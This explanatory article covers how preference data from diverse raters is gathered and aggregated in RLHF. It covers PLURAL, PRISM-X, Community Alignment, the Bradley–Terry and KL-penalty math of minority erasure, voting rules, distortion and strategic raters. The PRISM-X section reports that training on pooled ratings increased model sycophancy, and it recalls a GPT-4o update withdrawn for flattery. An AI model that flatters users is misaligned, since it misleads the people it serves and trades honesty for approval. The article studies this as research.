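PLURAL avoids the problem of recruiting raters by starting with the answers that 2,000 people in 20 countries gave to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. AI models turned these answers into about 500,000 invented comparisons. Training on the comparisons brought models 16% to 28% closer to the profiles of the five countries tested. When evaluators in India compared answers from a model trained on PLURAL with answers from one trained on Community Alignment, they judged the PLURAL model's answers more typical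 of their country 62% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 52%, too close to 50% to favor either model.

PLURAL covers four times as many countries, but the 2,000 people influence a model's training without having seen the answers they supposedly preferred. The method also reproduces whatever views respondents expressed, including that men should have more right to a job than women. Agarwal and colleagues leave others to decide what developers should do with such views.

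### What diverse raters reward

In September 2025, 530 of PRISM's participants, from 52 countries, came back to try models trained on their ratings. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the experiment in *PRISM-X*. Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B;
- the same model trained on all the PRISM participants' ratings together;
- the same model trained on those ratings, with an extra component that learned each person's individual preferences;
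- a Llama model whose instructions included a description of the participant.

After one answer from each model, participants chose the individually tailored model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the ordinary model 22.0% and the one with a description 17.7%. The order was the same after longer conversations. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the tailored model 5.8 points and the pooled model 4.3 points above the ordinary one. Most of the benefit therefore came from other people's ratings, and personal tailoring added only about 1.5 points.

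Kirk and colleagues suggest that even people who want some contradictory things share enough preferences for most of them to benefit from the same model. Another possibility is that participants had few chances to disagree about traditional values, because PRISM's answers seldom expressed them.

Some of the shared preferences are worrying. When GPT-5.4 scored the conversations on scales from 1 to 10, training on PRISM had raised the models' scores by 0.50 points for sycophancy, 0.63 for acting like a friend and 0.46 for specificity. Their first answers also grew from about 306 characters to 355.

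Participants gave higher ratings for all of this. Among answers of equal length, ratings were about 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy and 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity. Length explained much of the pooled model's advantage, though the tailored model kept a clear lead over the ordinary one. A wider range of raters would probably not have prevented the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025, because people in many countries seem to enjoy being flattered.

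Only about a third of the original participants returned, and they may like AI more than those who didn't. The poor result for written descriptions also may not apply to much larger models, which can make better use of such descriptions.

The experiment also casts doubt on simulated raters. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, based on their profile. Given the real conversations, it picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it avoided subjects that real people raised, such as abortion and Israel–Palestine. PLURAL may do better because it uses newer models and real survey answers about values, but those answers are still an uncertain guide to which chatbot reply a person would choose.

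### Who decided what to measure

Meta chose the five countries and decided which values to examine, though it first consulted about 200 participants in each country, who saw sample answers and wrote their own when none suited them. Meta then concentrated on Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions because these separated people's preferences best. But it had picked four candidate dimensions in advance, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed others. For example, a disagreement about how bluntly a chatbot should correct an older person could matter a great deal in India but fit neither dimension well.

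When Meta used Llama to generate prompts for Community Alignment, it told the model to avoid politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts. But at least ten people judged each generated prompt, so the dataset shows disagreement most clearly on subjects where values are likely to matter less.

Researchers are using both datasets. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, a study from November 2026, uses data from 1,029 people in PRISM and 200 in Community Alignment. But none of the papers on PRISM, Community Alignment or PRISM-X reports that a company used the data to train a model it released to the public. Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether one did. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) note in *Position*, citing Chalkidis's review, that major developers virtually stopped reporting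 their raters' backgrounds after 2022.

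## What happens to minority preferences when ratings are combined

Even if a developer recruits perfectly representative raters and offers them a wide choice of answers, training on their combined ratings can produce a model that almost never gives the answer a large minority prefers. A small invented example shows how this can happen.

### How 30% of the raters get 0.1% of the answers

Suppose raters compare two replies to someone who is grieving. Reply A is secular and reply B is religious. Of the raters, 70% choose A with probability 0.9, and the other 30% choose it with probability 0.1. Everyone rates the same number of pairs, so A's share of all the choices is:

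0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The reward model doesn't see who made each choice, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the gap between the two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that A wins:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.66 / 0.34) ≈ 0.66

(The gap and A's share are both about 0.66 by coincidence.)

Let p be the probability that the trained model gives A, and suppose the original model gave A and B equally often. With its penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, RLHF looks for the p that maximises:

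p × 0.66 − β × [p ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.5)]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far a model has moved. It is zero when p is 0.5 and grows as p moves away from that value. At the best p, a tiny further increase would add exactly as much penalty as reward, which gives:

0.66 = β × ln(p / (1 − p)), so p / (1 − p) = exp(0.66 / β)

With β = 0.1, the odds are exp(6.6), or about 760 to 1, so the model gives A 99.9% of the time. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) sets out the general solution, which multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

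The minority supplied 30% of the ratings, which reduced the gap in reward between replies A and B from 2.2 to 0.66. But users see A nearly every time with either gap. Recruiting more raters in the same proportions wouldn't change this, and even a minority of 45% would get reply B only 17% of the time.

The small penalty causes most of this. With β = 1, the model would give A 66% of the time, matching the raters' choices. But a penalty that large also weakens the effect of preferences that every group shares. If 90% of choices in every group went against a rude reply, the model would still give it 10% of the time.

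Some developers make the minority's position worse before training starts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of many prominent systems collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. With three randomly chosen raters per pair, A would win 73% of the time instead of 66%, and B would appear about once in 23,000 answers.

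Real training doesn't always match this calculation, which considers one question and assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Bhatia and colleagues' PPO models barely moved even when the winning and losing answers took opposite positions. But Ferrara and colleagues saw strong amplification with DPO. Their simulated raters judged answers signed with different names and were moderately biased, so that an average rater choosing between equally good answers would pick the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time. The model started out balanced, but after training it used the favoured kind 96% of the time.

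### Other ways to combine the same ratings

The table shows how often each group would get the reply it usually chooses under five rules.

| Rule | Majority | Minority | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF | 99.9% | 0.1% | The minority's reply almost disappears |
| Equal group weights | 50% | 50% | Somebody has to define the groups |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 50% | 50% | Fewer people get the reply they prefer |
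| Answers in proportion to support | 70% | 30% | The same question gets different answers |
| Personalisation | almost 100% | almost 100% | The system must know or guess a user's group |

Equal group weights would count each group's ratings as half of the total. A's share becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the two scores are equal and the model stays at 50%. This balance is fragile, because if the minority chose A 20% of the time instead of 10%, A's share would be 0.55 and the trained model would give A 88% of the time. The result is also less reliable when a group is small, since half of the outcome could depend on about ten raters.

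Stanford's course recommends milder corrections, such as weighting each person equally no matter how many ratings they supply, or giving each group its proportional share. These corrections matter when prolific raters dominate the data, but they change nothing here because the invented pool is already proportional.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training method that aims to make the least satisfied group of raters as satisfied as possible. To train several reward models, the algorithm assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the main model in steps, each time improving the score of whichever group is worst off.

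In the invented pool, any move away from 50% makes one group worse off, so the model stays there. The share of people who get the reply they prefer drops from 70% to 50%. A 1% minority would get the same treatment, because the rule ignores group size. The rule also requires comparing satisfaction between groups, but choices between pairs of replies can't show whether a religious user is as disappointed as a secular user.

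A proportional rule would randomly give A to 70% of users and B to 30%. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that varying the answers to a controversial question may be fairer than always giving the same one. But most religious users would get the secular reply, and some secular users would get the religious one. The rule would also be dangerous for factual questions. If 30% of raters preferred the wrong dose of a medicine, the model would recommend it 30% of the time. The paper also suggests listing several typical answers in one reply, which works for political questions but would be odd in a reply meant to comfort someone.

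Personalisation gives nearly everyone the reply they want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for it on the grounds that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. It seems clearly the best option for the grieving user, if the system knows what they believe. But guessing someone's religion from their conversations is intrusive, and a wrong guess could hurt them.

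Personalisation is less attractive when an answer affects other people. A user's wish for a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities is not a good reason to write one. Some systems also have to serve everyone, and Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a government that wants one system for all its citizens. They also warn that separate AI systems for separate groups could conflict with each other.

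### Why a compromise can win

The pooled rule favours the majority when there are only two answers, but it can favour a compromise when there are more. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's religion. They prove that the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, assuming that it can give any answer any score and that it learns from unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer from the set.

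Suppose there is a third reply, C, which asks whether the user has a faith before offering comfort. The 70% rank the replies A, C, B, and the 30% rank them C, B, A. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume everyone now sticks to their ranking. Then somebody adds reply D, a slightly worse rewording of B, which everyone ranks just below B.

| Reply | Borda count with A, B and C | Borda count after adding D |
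|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| D | – | 0.10 |

Once D is added, C wins, although 70% of raters still prefer A to C. This helps the minority, whose first choice is C. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over polarising ones, which critics say makes the results bland.

But C won only because someone added a near-copy of B, and nobody's opinion had changed. Conitzer and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies a serious weakness for chatbots, since two responses are often almost the same. When the candidates all come from one model, a minority's chances may depend on how often that model produces near-copies.

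Borda count also ignores how much people care. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer American students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. If 70% of students lose 1 point from a mention of the grants and 30% gain 10 (invented figures), the average student gains 2.3 points, but an answer that mentions them still loses 70% of the comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

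One method predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that raters may disagree for reasons the data doesn't record, but the developer still has to decide whose view to follow.

### What voting theory can promise

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers already run a kind of election whenever they pool ratings, and should choose the voting rule deliberately. Their paper proves no new theorem but draws on Arrow's 1951 result that, with three or more options, any rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one must either follow one person's ranking or break at least one of a few reasonable conditions. They conclude that developers should compare the faults of different rules. One of their proposals is to have a panel rank each set of answers, then combine the rankings by an explicit rule before training the reward model.

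Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test the usual method against two basic requirements, or axioms:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward model should too.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it should do so.

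If each rater ranks all the answers and the reward model scores an answer by adding up its features with fixed weights, Bradley–Terry training can fail both requirements. The weights that best fit the raters' big disagreements can get a small preference backwards, even one that every rater shares.

The researchers stress that these results are theoretical. A real reward model can use far more features than their examples, so we don't know how often it would make this mistake. They also propose a rule that meets both requirements, based on how many other answers each answer beats by a majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another method that meets these requirements and two more.

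None of this would help the 30% get reply B. Ge and colleagues' rule also puts first any answer that most raters rank first, so it would choose A. These axioms protect agreement and majorities, so a developer who wants to protect minorities has to add that aim separately.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how well an alignment method serves people on average. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means users could get as little as half the average satisfaction that was possible. The paper assumes that each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry formula. The results depend on s, which measures how reliably people pick the answer they like better.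 At s = 5, a person picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time.

If each rater makes one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

At s = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method can guarantee only 39% of the achievable satisfaction. Nash learning reaches this limit. It searches for a model whose answers would win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with any other permitted model's answers. For RLHF with no penalty, the proven guarantee at s = 5 is only 16%.

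RLHF can do far worse when it has to stay close to the original model and raters mostly compared answers that this model rarely gives. That could happen if a developer reuses ratings of another model's answers. But these are worst cases, and ordinary results may be much better.

Low distortion doesn't guarantee fairness to minorities. If both groups in the invented pool care equally strongly, A is the best single reply for the average person. Nash learning would therefore also move towards A as far as its limits allow.

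### Raters who exaggerate

Raters who understand the rule may gain by misreporting what they think. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third person reports a 3, the average is 5. If they report a 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they wanted.

The religious raters could do the same by choosing B every time instead of nine times out of ten. This would raise B's share of the model's answers from 0.1% to only 0.5% if they made up 30% of the pool, but from 17% to 55% if they made up 45%. Exaggeration therefore helps a group most when it is already close to winning. A majority can also gain from it. In the example with four replies, the 70% could restore A to first place by pretending to like C least.

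One person's exaggeration usually has little effect among thousands of ratings, so an organised group has an advantage. Arena's voters could coordinate fairly easily, but InstructGPT's contractors would have found it harder because OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. The Pravda network's millions of articles suggest that some groups will try to influence training if they can.

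In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) look for methods under which no rater gains by misreporting their preferences. They assume that each rater wants the model to match their own preferences, which depend on known features of the answers. They show that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF. With another existing method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to have a strong opinion about something nobody cares about.

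If a method is fully strategyproof, meaning no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, it can deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k raters. For a team of 40, about the size of InstructGPT's, that is 2.5%. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or only ever choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can leave nearly everyone unhappy.

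The researchers therefore settle for a method that leaves only a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median, while treating uncertain estimates cautiously. In the example with three ratings, the median is 6 whether the third person answers 3 or 0. The method needs a lot of data from each rater and extra assumptions about which combinations of features a model can produce. It also does not represent the minority, because when 70% of raters are on one side, the median rater is on that side too.

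### Experiments, and what developers use

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how well one reward model learns from two groups with different preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate the raters. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted their choices correctly 67% and 70% of the time. With a two-to-one majority, close to the ratio in the invented pool, accuracy was 73% for the majority and 49% for the minority, slightly below chance. At ten to one, accuracy for the minority was 42%.

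The researchers then compared the trained models with the original, a 7-billion-parameter model called Tulu 2. On one pair of groups, the MaxMin model beat Tulu 2 in 58% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 56% by the second's. A model trained on a ten-to-one mix of the groups won 56% and 45%. That difference overstates the benefit of MaxMin, which seems to have learned from equal groups. Ordinary RLHF with equal groups won 56% and 53%, so the gain from the method was small. The test also used only 50 prompts.

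In a smaller experiment with film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF satisfied both a majority who wanted positive text and a minority who wanted short text. A review can easily be positive and short, but a reply to a grieving person can't be both A and B.

Newer experiments mostly favour treating groups separately. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% in a controlled setting by learning different kinds of preference separately. This also narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

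In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested personalisation by group using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Their algorithm learned from one simulated comparison per person and could recommend different coffees to different groups, such as experts or parents. For the worst-served group, the algorithm's distortion averaged 1.08 (lower is better), compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which learned what the whole population liked. Nash learning therefore served that group worse than choosing a coffee at random, which scored 1.12. The algorithm has to know each person's groups during both training and use, and choosing a coffee is much simpler than writing a reply.

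Better sampling can help too. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found that models trained on ratings from representative panels did better than one trained on everyone in PRISM. Such panels correct an unrepresentative pool, but they would not give more weight to the 30% in the invented pool, who already had their fair share of the ratings.

No leading developer is publicly known to train a commercial chatbot with MaxMin-RLHF or a proportional rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the work on alternatives as not yet settled practice. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), companies collect and combine ratings in very different ways, and their technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all.

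Personalisation is the exception, since chatbots such as ChatGPT already adapt to a user's instructions and to information saved from earlier conversations. This helps users who say what they want, but new users get the default behaviour, where the pooled ratings matter most.

Anthropic used an explicit rule to protect minorities when it trained a research model on the American public's constitution. The rule multiplies the share of support in each group, so a principle favouring reply A with the support of 90% of one group and 10% of the other would score only 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1). A principle favouring reply B with the opposite support would get the same score. The constitution would include neither, and how the model comforted people would depend on its earlier training.
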